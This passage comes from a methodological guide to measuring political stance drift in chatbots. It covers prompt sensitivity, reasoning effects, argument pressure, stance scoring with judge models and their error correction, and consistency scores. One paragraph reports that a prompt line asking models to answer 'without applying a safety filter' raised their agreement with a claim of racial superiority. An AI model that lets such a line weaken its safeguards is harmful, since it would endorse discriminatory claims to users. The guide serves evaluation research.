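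Translation accounts for only part of the differences between languages. Levy Yeyati and colleagues repeated the test with fresh machine translations, and 12 of the 13 clearest differences kept their direction and remained clear. Rewording changed the results more. GPT-3.5's two-point gap between Spanish and English disappeared when they paraphrased the questions, and a different political test produced a different pattern of gaps. They also cite a 2026 study by Weeber and colleagues that found very few differences between five Western European languages. The auditor therefore shouldn't expect a given language to shift models' answers in a predictable direction, and needs a separate baseline for each language, with June's Spanish answers compared only with March's Spanish answers to the same translation.

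### Answer format, sampling and reasoning

In a September 2026 study, Debevc and colleagues showed that many small choices in how a test is given can move a political score. They gave the Political Compass to eight open-weight models in 14 languages and varied the instructions, the context, and the labels and order of the answer options. Changing the language often moved a model's score by 0.5 to 0.8 points on the 20-point scale. Instructions and answer format also had effects too large to ignore.

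Option order alone can make a model appear to hold a political position. A model that always picked the first option, "strongly disagree", would score 4.36 points toward the authoritarian end of the social axis, regardless of the questions' content. The researchers remove this effect by reversing the options, the labels, or both, and averaging the results. An auditor who asks yes-or-no questions can do much the same by offering "yes or no" half the time and "no or yes" the other half, on both dates.

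A single sentence of context can also affect the answers. One version of the prompt told the models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". In an exploratory comparison on a four-step scale of agreement, this raised average agreement with a claim of racial superiority by 1.32 steps and with a claim about astrology by 1.20. The models had become more willing to agree in general. A provider could cause a similar shift by adding a non-political line to the system prompt, so it is worth keeping the system prompt, when it is available, to replay the questions with it later.

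Setting the temperature to zero moves much of the noise elsewhere instead of removing it. In the larger models that Debevc and colleagues tested, higher temperatures spread the probability over more of the answer options, while lower ones made the results more sensitive to small changes in the prompt, so the total noise hardly changed. An auditor who uses one wording at temperature zero may get the same answer twenty times and mistake it for a firm stance. It's better to use the setting that users get, or a temperature of one, and to repeat the question.

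Reasoning affects both a model's measured position and the scatter in its answers. Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025), in *Think Again! The Effect of Test-Time Compute on Preferences, Opinions, and Beliefs*, asked ten models each question five times. Nine of the ten gave less consistent answers when told to reason first. Reasoning also made GPT-4o's opinions stronger, from 0.45 to 0.64 on a scale from neutral to extreme, and Llama 3.3's weaker, from 0.79 to 0.69. Debevc and colleagues found less scatter when they switched on the Qwen models' built-in reasoning, but they compared answers across different prompts, whereas Kour and colleagues repeated the same prompt. The Qwen models' economic scores also moved 0.33 points to the left. These models are old now, and the size of the effects will differ in current ones. The results are still a strong argument for testing with reasoning both on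 and off, as is the case of Kaplan's fine-tuned model, whose drift almost vanished when it reasoned.

### Pressure from arguments

A user may also argue back. *PReSS* (Kabir, Esterling and Dong, 2025) measured how well a stance survives this. It gave 12 models 19 economic statements from the Political Compass, each on a different topic. Each model saw every statement three times: on its own, with an argument in its favour, and in negated form with an argument for the negation. The models replied in their own words, and a text classifier labelled each reply as agreeing or disagreeing. A stance counted as stable if the arguments did not flip it.

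The left-leaning models had unstable stances in 52% of cases and the right-leaning ones in 42%. A model's overall lean also poorly predicted its position on single topics, since the left-leaning models took a right-leaning position 28% of the time.

When Kabir and colleagues fine-tuned some of the models toward the right, about 58% of the unstable left-leaning stances became stable right-leaning ones. Stable left-leaning stances made that change much less often. An auditor could therefore test stability before an update to identify the topics on which the model's stance is most likely to change.

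Some of the instability may be agreeableness. A model that agrees with every statement would agree with both a statement and its negation, and so count as unstable. The models were also small or old, and the pressure was a single argument inside the prompt rather than a user objecting for ten turns. A modest version of the test is still easy to add to an audit. The auditor writes one counter-argument for each of ten questions, uses the same text on both dates, and counts how many answers are reversed.

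### Fixed conditions or realistic ones

If the auditor sends the same text with the same settings in March and June, and the answers differ by more than chance would explain, something almost certainly changed on the provider's side. But the result applies only to the conditions she chose, and the OpenAI scores in English show how much a test under those conditions can miss.

The alternative is to sample from the range of conditions users ask under, which vary in language, conversation history, phrasing and the user's politics. This shows how widely a shift occurs across those conditions. But if the June sample has more conservatives or more Spanish speakers than the March sample, the average stance can differ even if the model is unchanged. Drawing the sample once and using it on both dates avoids this problem.

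For each version of a model, Debevc and colleagues used Latin hypercube sampling to draw 300 of the 134,400 combinations of conditions their design allowed. With this method, every setting of a condition appears about equally often, so each of the 14 languages came up about 21 times. This small sample gives a good average over many conditions, but it includes too few draws of any one combination to show whether a shift affects only, for example, conservatives who write in Spanish. It also doesn't reproduce the real mixture of users, which only the provider knows.

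Most auditors would do better with a small crossed design. They pick the few conditions most likely to matter, choose two or three settings for each, and ask every question under every combination of settings in both March and June. Repeating the same combinations still isolates change between the two dates, and using several gives some idea of how widely the result holds.

For the immigration audit, three conditions seem worth crossing: the stated asker (none, progressive or conservative), the language (English or Spanish) and reasoning (on or off). That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. Asking forty questions twice under each combination, once with the options in reverse order, produces 960 answers per date. A control topic of the same size and a second date bring the total to 3,840. Each question gets 24 answers per date, barely more than the twenty in the simple audit, so most of the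 gain comes from spreading the answers over different combinations instead of collecting them all under one.

The invented results below combine the two languages. Each figure is the number of supportive answers out of 160.

| Stated asker | Reasoning off, March | Reasoning off, June | Reasoning on, March | Reasoning on, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 97 | 82 | 83 |
| Progressive | 102 | 117 | 104 | 103 |
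| Conservative | 58 | 74 | 54 | 56 |
| Total out of 480 | 240 | 288 | 240 | 242 |

Overall support rose from 50% to 55%. Without reasoning, it rose from 50% to 60%, while with reasoning it hardly changed. The rise without reasoning was similar for all three askers, so the model has not simply become more deferential.

The auditor should be more confident of the rise than of its dependence on reasoning. If the answers were independent coin tosses, chance would produce a change of 48 out of 480 about once in 500 comparisons, but a difference this large between the two changes about once in thirty. The twelve separate combinations are noisier. Each has only eighty answers per date, and chance alone would typically move it by about eight points, so she shouldn't go looking for the one that moved most.

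Memory and web search stay off in this design. To see whether a shift also appears in the ordinary product, she can ask ten of the questions in the chatbot's own app on both dates, with default settings, and report those answers separately.

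## Turning answers into stance scores

So far the invented chatbot has answered only yes or no, so the auditor could score each answer from the support coding alone. But a real chatbot asked whether the country should take more refugees usually writes several paragraphs, and the auditor has to decide what position they express before she can score the answer.

### Stance detection

Stance detection is computational linguists' term for assigning a text a stance toward a stated target. It became a standard task in 2016, when Saif Mohammad and colleagues ran a competition at the SemEval workshop to detect stance in tweets. The labels have barely changed since then, and *Large Language Models Meet Stance Detection* (2025), a survey of the field, lists them as favor, against and none.

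Stance is the position a text supports, while sentiment is how positive or negative it sounds. "It is shameful that we turn these families away" sounds negative but supports admitting refugees. "Refugees are brave people, and we can help them best close to their homes" sounds warm but opposes admitting more. Scoring stance by sentiment would get both wrong, and it would also make a chatbot that had only become more cheerful appear friendlier to immigration.

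The judge needs the full proposal that the auditor wrote down as the target, not just its topic. This avoids some confusion about what an answer supports or opposes. Bhatia and colleagues gave their judge the question, the answer and a topic such as immigration, which doesn't settle whether praise for immigrants counts as support for immigration. *Whose Side Are You On?* tested models on politicians' posts. Two annotators examined 90 responses in detail and found seven that assessed a person, group or country instead of the proposal in the post.

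### Scoring methods and their costs

With multiple-choice questions, the auditor can take a score directly from the model's probabilities. Moore and colleagues recorded the probabilities of "A" and "B" instead of the printed letter. If "A" has a probability of 0.6, one query gives a score of 0.6. Counting letters over twenty repeats would estimate the same score only to within about 0.2 either way. Moore and colleagues also checked that the models printed one of the letters, since the probability of "A" means little if the model was about to write a sentence.

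This takes few queries where it works, but not every provider supplies the probabilities. Anthropic couldn't get them for GPT-5. If a model reasons before it answers, the probability of each letter also depends on the reasoning it has just written, so each query again gives only one random sample. A bigger problem is that the letter may not match the stance the model takes when it writes a full reply. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Gemma 3 12B gave stable multiple-choice answers on 1,460 posts, but its written replies took the same stance on only 60% of them.

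Open answers are closer to what users see, but a person or a model has to read and score them. Small ready-made classifiers are nearly free but can fail. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) tested one from an earlier study of political bias and found it unsatisfactory when compared with 264 answers that two of the authors had labelled by hand. A judge model costs a little more. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), a study of how to monitor judges, put the price of a call to a strong judge at about 0.16 cents, so scoring all 3,840 answers in the crossed design would cost about six dollars.

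A judge's label doesn't show how probable the judge considered each option. Bhatia and colleagues instead took the probabilities that GPT-4o gave to "support", "neutral" and "oppose", and averaged them over five answers to each of fifty questions per topic. Suppose the judge gives every March answer a 0.55 probability of support and every June answer 0.70. All the labels are "support" on both dates, but the average probability has risen by 0.15. Hedged positions are common. Of the 90 responses that annotators examined in *Whose Side Are You On?*, 22 agreed or disagreed only weakly, while the judge had mislabelled just three. However, the probability measures how sure the judge is, not quite how strongly the answer takes a side. A graded scale, such as the one from +2 to −2 in the Swedish study, measures strength directly.

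An answer can also favour a side without stating a position, for example by giving four arguments for admitting refugees and one against. A judge can catch this with a rubric, which is a list of specific faults to look for. OpenAI had GPT-5 list every instance of the five faults in its rubric, including one-sided coverage, before giving a score, but the total doesn't show which side benefits. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat countries in conflict, solves this by making the judge name the country that each inconsistency favours and quote both responses as evidence. An auditor could do the same with "more immigration" and "less immigration". Rubric scores have no natural neutral point, though. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero, so an auditor can learn much less from a single score than from a change in the score.

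### Ratings by people

The most expensive option is to ask the public. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models and asked Americans to compare pairs of anonymised answers. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 ratings from 10,007 people, about 18 each. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned toward Democratic views. They saw Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted, and they saw less slant when the models were told to be neutral. Stanford's business school reports that people perceived nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

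These ratings measure perceived slant, which depends on the reader as well as the text. An accurate answer about crime rates among immigrants can look slanted to someone who believes the rates are higher. A news story in May could also make the same answer look more left-leaning in June. If one group rated the March answers in March and another rated the June answers in June, a change in public perception could look like drift in the model.

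The head-to-head format avoids this. The auditor shows each rater a March answer and a June answer to the same question, undated and in random order, and asks which is more favourable to immigration or whether there is no difference. If the model has not changed, March and June answers should win about equally often. If support rose from 50% to 60% and raters read every answer correctly, June would win about 120 of 400 comparisons and March about 80.

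### Refusals, balanced answers and answers that miss the point

If the chatbot answers the eight-question family in its own words, many of its answers may take no side, and whether the auditor finds drift can depend on how she codes them.

| Answer | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Supports easier immigration | 80 | 80 |
| Opposes it | 60 | 40 |
| Gives both sides without choosing | 10 | 10 |
| Refuses | 10 | 30 |
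| Total | 160 | 160 |

Support makes up 50% of all answers on both dates. It rises from 53% to 62% if she leaves out refusals, and from 57% to 67% if she also leaves out balanced answers. All three calculations are correct, but none shows that the chatbot now refuses in many cases where it used to argue against immigration.

Published studies differ in how they handle neutral answers and refusals. Bhatia and colleagues' judge prompt counts an answer as neutral if it takes neither side or avoids expressing a stance. The prompt in *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) gives the same code to a text that is neutral, applies equally to both options, or cites insufficient information. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), which compares ways of writing political prompts, excludes refusals but reports their rates, which were 5% for prompts built from templates and 2% for prompts written by a model.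 Excluding so few does little harm if the rate stays the same between dates, but an update can change it. *Whose Side Are You On?* compared three model families before and after instruction tuning (training to follow requests) and found that the share of neutral answers rose from 3% to 22%, 0% to 11% and 5% to 16%.

A balanced answer also gives the user something different from a refusal. Anthropic scores the two separately. In its 2025 test, Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of responses and refused in 5%, while Llama 4 acknowledged them in 31% and refused in 9%. Judges don't always distinguish the two. GPT-5, which Anthropic used as a judge, sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed although one said little more than that the issue was complex. The judge's instructions should therefore define such a response as a refusal.

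The auditor does best to give each answer one of five codes: support, oppose, balanced, refusal, or off the point. The last corresponds to the "unrelated" label in *Only a Little to the Left*. She can merge codes later, but splitting one means scoring everything again. Her headline figures are the changes in support and opposition, each as a share of all answers. In the table, support does not change, opposition falls by 12.5 points, and refusals rise by the same amount.

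She should also look at which questions the chatbot refuses. *Poli-Bias* counts a refusal as unequal treatment if the model refuses for one country and complies for the other. If the chatbot refused only the four restrictive questions in the immigration family, leaving out refusals would upset the balance between expansive and restrictive questions.

### Checking the judge against people

Researchers validate a judge by comparing its labels with those of people or, often, another model. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) used three volunteers, who rated the political lean of 100 answers on a seven-point scale, and compared their average rating with that of three judge models. The table lists this result alongside others. Kappa and alpha measure agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

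| Study | What it compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Bhatia and colleagues | GPT-4o with two of the authors, 100 answers | 92% |
| Bhatia and colleagues | GPT-4o with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25,000 answers | 93% |
| *Whose Side Are You On?* | Gemma 3 27B with annotators, 35 replies and 35 comments on quoted posts | 89% and 80% |
| *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* | Three models with three volunteers, 100 answers | Correlation of 0.63 |
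| Moore and colleagues | Llama 3, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus with each other | Median kappa of about 0.7 |
| *Templated or fully synthetic?* | Three models with each other | Alpha of 0.91 and 0.82 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5, on even-handedness | 92% |
| Anthropic | People with each other, in a similar test | 85% |

The agreement figures between models show that the result doesn't depend much on the choice of judge, but they can't show that the judges are right, because models that learned from similar text can make the same mistakes. Moore and colleagues make the same point about their own kappa, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, warns that agreement among model judges is not sufficient validation. Anthropic's comparison may mean that models apply a rubric more consistently than people do, or that models all miss something that people don't.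 The 85% also came from a different test, so the seven-point gap is only a rough guide.

The comparisons with people use few answers. An agreement of 92% on 100 answers is compatible with a true rate between about 85% and 96%. Bhatia and colleagues had 11 topics, so an even spread would have put only about nine of the checked answers on each. The annotators of *Whose Side Are You On?* also saw the judge's label before deciding whether it was correct, and people tend to accept a plausible label that they might not have chosen. Hiding the labels from annotators, as *Poli-Bias* did, gives a fairer test. Annotators also disagree with each other, so a judge should not be expected to match any one of them perfectly. For *Only a Little to the Left*, two authors labelled answers independently and reached a kappa of 0.68 before they discussed their differences.

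The correlation of 0.63 is the most worrying one in the table. It means that the judges' scores account for about 40% of the variation in the human ratings. The researchers deliberately picked the condition on which their judges agreed least, so this is closer to a worst case than to a typical result.

### Political bias in the judge

A panel of judges can agree closely and still lean to one side. *PoliticsBench* (2026), a test of political values in role-play, used Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges because earlier results had placed them at different points on the political spectrum. Their kappas were between 0.84 and 0.91. When they scored three control answers on a scale where positive means left, the left-leaning answer averaged 50.1, the right-leaning one −62.3, and the balanced one 15.5.

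The judges' error depends on the kind of answer, so it may not cancel out when the auditor subtracts March from June, and it can look like drift. With the *PoliticsBench* scores, a model that wrote left-leaning answers half the time and right-leaning ones the other half in March would average −6.1. If it wrote only balanced answers in June, it would average 15.5. It would appear to have moved more than 21 points to the left, when it had only stopped taking sides. Three control answers are too few for the exact figures to be reliable, and the "balanced" one may itself have leaned left. But an auditor can easily run the same check with twenty balanced answers about immigration.

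In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026), models asked to classify news articles frequently labelled neutral ones as left-leaning. They recognised 19.2% of far-left content and only 2.0% of far-right content. If models like these were used to score answers, a shift toward either extreme would be hard to detect, and a shift to the far right would be almost impossible to detect.

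A text's style can also affect its stance score. *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (2025) found that models' stance labels varied with the complexity of the text. GPT-3.5 and Llama, for example, tended to label highly complex texts as opposing gay rights. These models are old, and current judges may not have the same bias, but it is still worth testing for because a new version of a chatbot often writes differently from the old one even when its views are the same.

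### What judging errors do to a measured shift

Suppose every answer either supports or opposes immigration, and a judge labels 92% of each kind correctly. In March, half the answers support immigration. The judge labels 92% of those as supporting, which adds 46 points to measured support, and mislabels 8% of the opposing answers, which adds 4, so measured support is 50%. In June, true support is 60%, and measured support is 0.92 × 60 + 0.08 × 40 = 58.4%. Measured support has therefore risen by 8.4 points, while true support has risen by 10.

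Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general formula. Let θ be the true share of supporting answers, *q*₁ the proportion of supporting answers that the judge labels correctly, and *q*₀ the same proportion for opposing answers. The measured share *p* is then

*p* = *q*₁θ + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − θ).

Subtracting March from June shows that the judge multiplies any true change by *q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1, which is 0.84 here. As long as both rates stay the same and the judge does better than chance, its errors can shrink a shift but can't create or reverse one.

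Changing the judge removes that protection. If the new judge labels 18% of opposing answers as support instead of 8%, it scores true support of 50% as 46 + 9 = 55%. An auditor who scored March with the old judge and June with the new one would report a five-point rise even though support had not changed. If true support had fallen to 45%, she would measure 51.3% and still report a slight rise.

Overall accuracy isn't enough to work this out. When the answers are evenly split, a judge that is right 92% of the time might be right on 92% of each kind, or on all the supporting answers and 84% of the opposing ones. In the second case it reads 50% as 58%. The auditor therefore needs both rates, which she estimates by labelling some answers by hand. She can then turn the formula round to recover the true share:

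θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

For June this gives (0.584 + 0.92 − 1) / 0.84 = 0.60. Epidemiologists have used the same correction since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The correction adds uncertainty of its own because the hand-labelled sample is small, so it helps only if the judge is accurate enough. A result from Lee and colleagues implies that when true support is near 50% and the judge is equally accurate on both sides, the judge must be right more than about 85% of the time. Below that, the auditor gets a better estimate by ignoring the judge and averaging her hand labels. If the judge is right 92% of the time, 100 hand labels plus a very large number of judged answers give about the same precision as 240 hand labels alone. Lee and colleagues tried seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, and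 none was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone, though GPT-4.1 mini was on an easier benchmark.

Even an unchanged judge can have different error rates on two models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judges mark two models' answers to exam questions with known solutions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 in biology, but one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind because it was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Correcting both models' scores with the same pair of error rates widened that gap to 33 points. Marking biology is a different task from detecting stance, but error rates could also differ between versions in the immigration audit. If June's version words its opposition more gently, the judge might mislabel 18% of June's opposing answers and only 8% of March's, and the false five-point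 rise would return with the same judge.

To guard against this, the auditor has to label answers from both dates and estimate the error rates separately, which takes more labeling and makes the result less precise. Suppose she has 400 independent answers per date. If she labels 50 supporting and 50 opposing answers by hand and assumes that the error rates are the same on both dates, the corrected rise is 10 points, give or take about 8. If she instead labels 100 answers from each date and estimates the rates separately, the corrected rise is still 10 points, but the margin grows to about 12, so she can no longer rule out no change.

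For a single family, she may do better to label every answer by hand. Eight hundred answers at half a minute each take less than seven hours, ideally split between two people. The judge is worth using in larger designs, where the hand labels are used mainly to check whether its two error rates look similar in March and June. If the rates clearly differ, she should rely on the hand labels and make a weaker claim.

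### Keeping the judge fixed

Providers update judges as well as chatbots. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had successive versions of three open-weight models score the same set of machine-learning research proposals. The newer Qwen was more lenient than its predecessor by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Gemma was stricter on a set of test cases, but on a broader sample the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The newer Mistral gave 93% of the proposals in the main pool the same score, even though it wrote specific comments on each one. A stance judge that failed like this might label nearly every answer neutral, and the scores from two dates would then look the same even if the tested model's stance had changed a lot.

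These failures need different remedies. If the new judge has moved all scores up or down together, the auditor can convert the old scores to the new scale. If it ranks the answers differently, no conversion will work, because two answers that used to have the same score now have different ones. If it no longer distinguishes between answers, she shouldn't use it. Zhang and Yang suggest checking for these failures with about 200 trial calls on examples from the same field. The field matters because the Mistral version that failed on research proposals still distinguished between pieces of code.

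A fixed set of hand-labelled answers, which Li calls anchors, can also reveal a change to the judge that its provider hasn't announced. The judge rescores the anchors at regular intervals, and because the texts and labels never change, any lasting movement in the scores must come from the judge. In Li's tests, which measured response quality and not stance, this method detected an unannounced switch from one Gemini model to another in all 60 runs and never attributed the change to the system under test. After a change to the judge's instructions, it identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs. Anchors are especially useful when the judge and the chatbot come from the same company, since one update could affect both.

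The safest way to compare answers from two dates is to score them together with one frozen judge. A frozen judge is an open-weight model whose exact weights the auditor has saved, run with the same instructions and settings throughout. To compare March with June, for example, she shuffles the stored March answers together with the June ones and scores them all in a single run.

The judge should not be told which model or version gave each answer, or when. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that ten models gave higher scores to work labelled as their own and lower scores to work labelled as another's, regardless of who produced it. Without the labels, the preference for their own work disappeared. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), Claude rated one text 0.77 points higher when the label attributed it to a rival. Neither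 study used dates as labels, but "new version" could plausibly have a similar effect, and removing dates, version numbers and model names takes little effort. Some clues will remain in the answers themselves, such as a mention in a June answer of a law passed in May.

If the auditor later wants a better judge, she can have it score every stored answer from every date. She then compares the new scores only with each other.

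## Measuring how consistent a model is within a topic

Scoring gives the auditor a share of supportive answers for each question in the family. Before comparing March with June, she can check how close the March shares are to one another. If they are close, one average describes the topic fairly. If they aren't, she needs to know that before interpreting a change in the average.

### Four kinds of consistency

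Moore and colleagues define four kinds of consistency, according to what differs between the answers they compare.

| Consistency | What differs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The wording of one question | Two ways of asking whether euthanasia is morally acceptable |
| Topic | The question, within one family | Whether euthanasia is morally acceptable and whether it should be legal |
| Use-case | The task | Choosing "yes" or "no", and writing a paragraph of arguments on the same question |
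| Language | The translation | The same question in English, Chinese, German and Japanese |

Only topic consistency compares different questions. The other three measures keep the question and change how the auditor asks it, so when they are low, some of the apparent disagreement within a family may come from the wording, the task or the translation. A single reply can also be inconsistent. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) had eight models choose an answer about a social stereotype and explain the choice. The choice and the explanation conflicted in 34% of the responses, though a forced choice, such as one that completes a sentence, isn't always an endorsement.

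### The inconsistency score

The simplest measure counts how often the preferred answer changes, but it can miss large shifts in probability. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) gives the example of a model that assigns two options probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 in one run and 0.4 and 0.6 in another. The second option is more probable both times, so the count is zero.

Moore and colleagues instead use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares whole distributions. Let *P* and *Q* be the distributions of stances on two questions, and let *M* be the distribution halfway between them. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of *P* from *M* adds up, over the stances *c*,

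KL(*P*‖*M*) = Σ *P*(*c*) ln[*P*(*c*) / *M*(*c*)].

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average for the two questions:

JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P*‖*M*) + ½ KL(*Q*‖*M*).

It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it doesn't depend on which comes first.

Moore and colleagues define a family's inconsistency score as the average distance between its questions and their centroid, which is the distribution with the smallest average divergence from all the questions. Their formula has no square root, but the maximum they report for two stances, about 0.46, is correct only if each distance is the square root of the divergence. Without the root, the maximum would be 0.22. A model reaches the maximum by always supporting the target on half the questions and never on the other half. With "neutral" as a third stance, the maximum is about 0.56.

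Suppose a family has four questions, and the model supports immigration in 80% of its answers on refugees and foreign workers and in 20% on undocumented and settled residents. By symmetry, the centroid is 50% support and 50% opposition. For the refugee question, *P* is (0.8, 0.2), the centroid is (0.5, 0.5), and the halfway distribution is (0.65, 0.35). Then:

- from the question to the halfway point, 0.8 ln(0.8/0.65) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.35) = 0.0542
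- from the centroid to the halfway point, 0.5 ln(0.5/0.65) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.35) = 0.0472
- the average is 0.0507, and its square root is 0.225.

The other three questions are equally far from the centroid, so the family's score is 0.225, about half the maximum.

### The 2024 findings

Moore and colleagues applied the score to American topics in English. They compared the chat version of Llama 3 with its base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, and with 84 people.

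| | Mean inconsistency | Lowest topic | Highest topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, chat version | 0.19 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3, base model | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| People | 0.29 | 0 | 0.44 |

The chat model's consistency depended heavily on the topic. It scored about 0.4 on euthanasia and zero on women's rights, while the base model scored about 0.2 and 0.1. Chat models were also more consistent on uncontroversial topics, such as national parks, than on controversial ones. The difference was more than twofold for Llama 3 but about 17% for GPT-4o.

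These results do not show that the model was more coherent than people, because the researchers recorded the model's probabilities but only a yes or no from each person. Someone who leans 60–40 toward a policy on every question may well answer yes to some and no to others, whereas a model with a probability of 0.6 on every question scores zero for inconsistency. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that this probably exaggerates human inconsistency, and the gap narrows when they use a measure based only on the chosen answers.

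The high score for euthanasia is also partly due to the questions. Two of the five ask for predictions about the risks of legalisation. If a yes to those two counts as opposition, a person who firmly supports legal euthanasia but believes both risks are real scores about 0.44, almost the maximum, without contradicting themselves. Someone with a consistent view is much less likely to give mixed answers to the women's rights questions, such as whether women deserve equal pay for equal work.

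### Instability under repetition and rewording

Earlier work had made models look much less stable. In *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) changed the answer labels, reversed their order and negated the questions. Moore and colleagues note that even changes such as an extra space had large effects in that study, but that its models had 13 billion parameters or fewer.

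In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) also found that consistency depended on model size. They tested six models on 239 policy statements from European voting advice applications, using paraphrases, negations and rewrites with the opposite meaning. On a sample of fifty statements, they compared the models with six students. The largest model, Llama 2 70B, was about as consistent as the students on paraphrases, with a kappa of 0.89 between a statement and its paraphrase, compared with 0.90 for the students. It was much less consistent than they were on negated statements, where perfect consistency would give −1, the model reached −0.36 and the students reached −0.69.

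A model can pass such tests without having a consistent stance on a topic. When Ceron and colleagues kept only the statements a model answered reliably, they still found no clear position on restricting migration.

Newer results suggest that it is mainly small models whose answers change when a question is repeated. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, asked multiple-choice questions ten times each and counted a model as consistent on a question if at least nine answers matched. Models with 2 to 8 billion parameters were typically consistent on 50% to 85% of questions, while three models with 50 to 80 billion were consistent on 96% to 99% at their best temperature settings. These questions had correct answers, however, and a model that reliably repeats a fact may not repeat an opinion as reliably. *AI Debaters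 are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that four larger models were generally consistent on moral dilemmas asked six times each, though OpenAI's o3 varied more than the other three.

Models' answers still depend on how a question is worded. Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, found that many models said "yes" more often when the question included a phrase seeking agreement, and that replacing a word with its antonym was especially disruptive. *Prompting from the bench* (2025), a study of how models judge the ordinary meaning of words, tested 15 models on nine forms of each question. In 2,061 of 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, the model gave each of the two possible judgments at least once. This is a strict test of consistency, because one differing answer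 out of nine is enough to fail, and each additional form gives the model another chance to fail.

In a fairer comparison by Gan and colleagues, the models changed their answer in 10.5% of cases across three wordings of the same question. They also changed it in 6.3% of cases across three identical requests, even with the temperature set to zero. So more than half of the changes that seemed to come from rewording would probably have happened without it.

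### Why the score cannot detect drift

Suppose the chatbot supports immigration in 80% of its answers to every question in March and 20% in June. Within each month, the distributions for all the questions are identical, so the centroid coincides with them and every distance is zero. The inconsistency score is therefore zero on both dates, even though the chatbot has reversed its stance, with a drift magnitude of −0.60 for support.

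The same is true of scores other than zero. Replacing every share of support *p* with 1 − *p* only swaps the labels "support" and "oppose", which doesn't affect the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The four-question family above would still score 0.225 if the model turned against refugees and foreign workers and came to favour undocumented and settled residents as strongly as it had favoured the first two groups.

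Smaller shifts can be just as hard to see. The eight-question family from the earlier audit scores about 0.06 in March and 0.07 in June, even though its average support rises from 50% to 60%.

A model can also score well while barely responding to the questions. A model that assigned even odds to every answer would be perfectly consistent, which is one possible reason for the base model's low scores. Caspar Oesterheld, in a post on the forum LessWrong about consistency as a test of philosophical competence, accounts for constant answers by dividing the inconsistency between rewordings by the variance of the model's answers across the dataset. An auditor can do something similar by checking that stances differ more between topics than within them.

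In *VALCON*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a case in which a model looked more consistent than it was. They told models to write examples that complied with or violated a principle, then had each model judge its own examples without seeing the instructions. Qwen3-14B's judgments matched the intended label 93% of the time, but only 9% of its examples were meant as violations, when about half should have been. Weighting the two kinds equally reduced the figure to 68%. These numbers imply that the model agreed with itself on about 99% of the compliant examples and only 36% of the violations.

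### What consistency adds to an audit

The score is most useful alongside the average, because it can show that a model's stance has shifted on only some of the questions in a family. Suppose all four questions start at 80% support.

| | Support on the four questions | Average | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 80%, 80%, 80%, 80% | 80% | 0 |
| June, all questions move | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 0 |
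| June, two questions move | 80%, 80%, 20%, 20% | 50% | 0.225 |

The two June results have the same drift magnitude, but the auditor should investigate them differently. For the result in the last row, the auditor should look for a cause that affects only two of the issues, such as a new instruction about undocumented migrants.

A partial shift can also lower the score. If the two questions at 20% later returned to 80%, inconsistency would fall to zero. The score can change slightly even when all questions move equally, because the same difference in percentage points raises the score more near 0% or 100%. Two questions at 40% and 60% score 0.07, but after both rise by thirty points they score 0.09. The auditor should therefore treat a changed score as a reason to check the individual questions.

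Before doing that, she needs to know how large a score chance alone would produce. With twenty answers per question, a model whose true support was exactly 50% on all eight questions would still score about 0.06 on average. The family scored the same in March, so the differences she saw between its questions may be only sampling noise. Quadrupling the number of answers would halve the score that chance produces.

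Oesterheld gives a correction for the same problem when comparing two questions. On average, the squared difference between two sample averages overstates the true squared difference by the sum of the two variances divided by the number of answers to each question. In March, the chatbot gave 11 supportive answers out of 20 on taking more refugees and 5 out of 20 on making employers advertise jobs locally. The squared difference is 0.30², or 0.09, and subtracting 0.023 for noise leaves 0.067, or a gap of about 26 points instead of 30. The corrected square can be negative for a single pair, so it is better to average it over many pairs.

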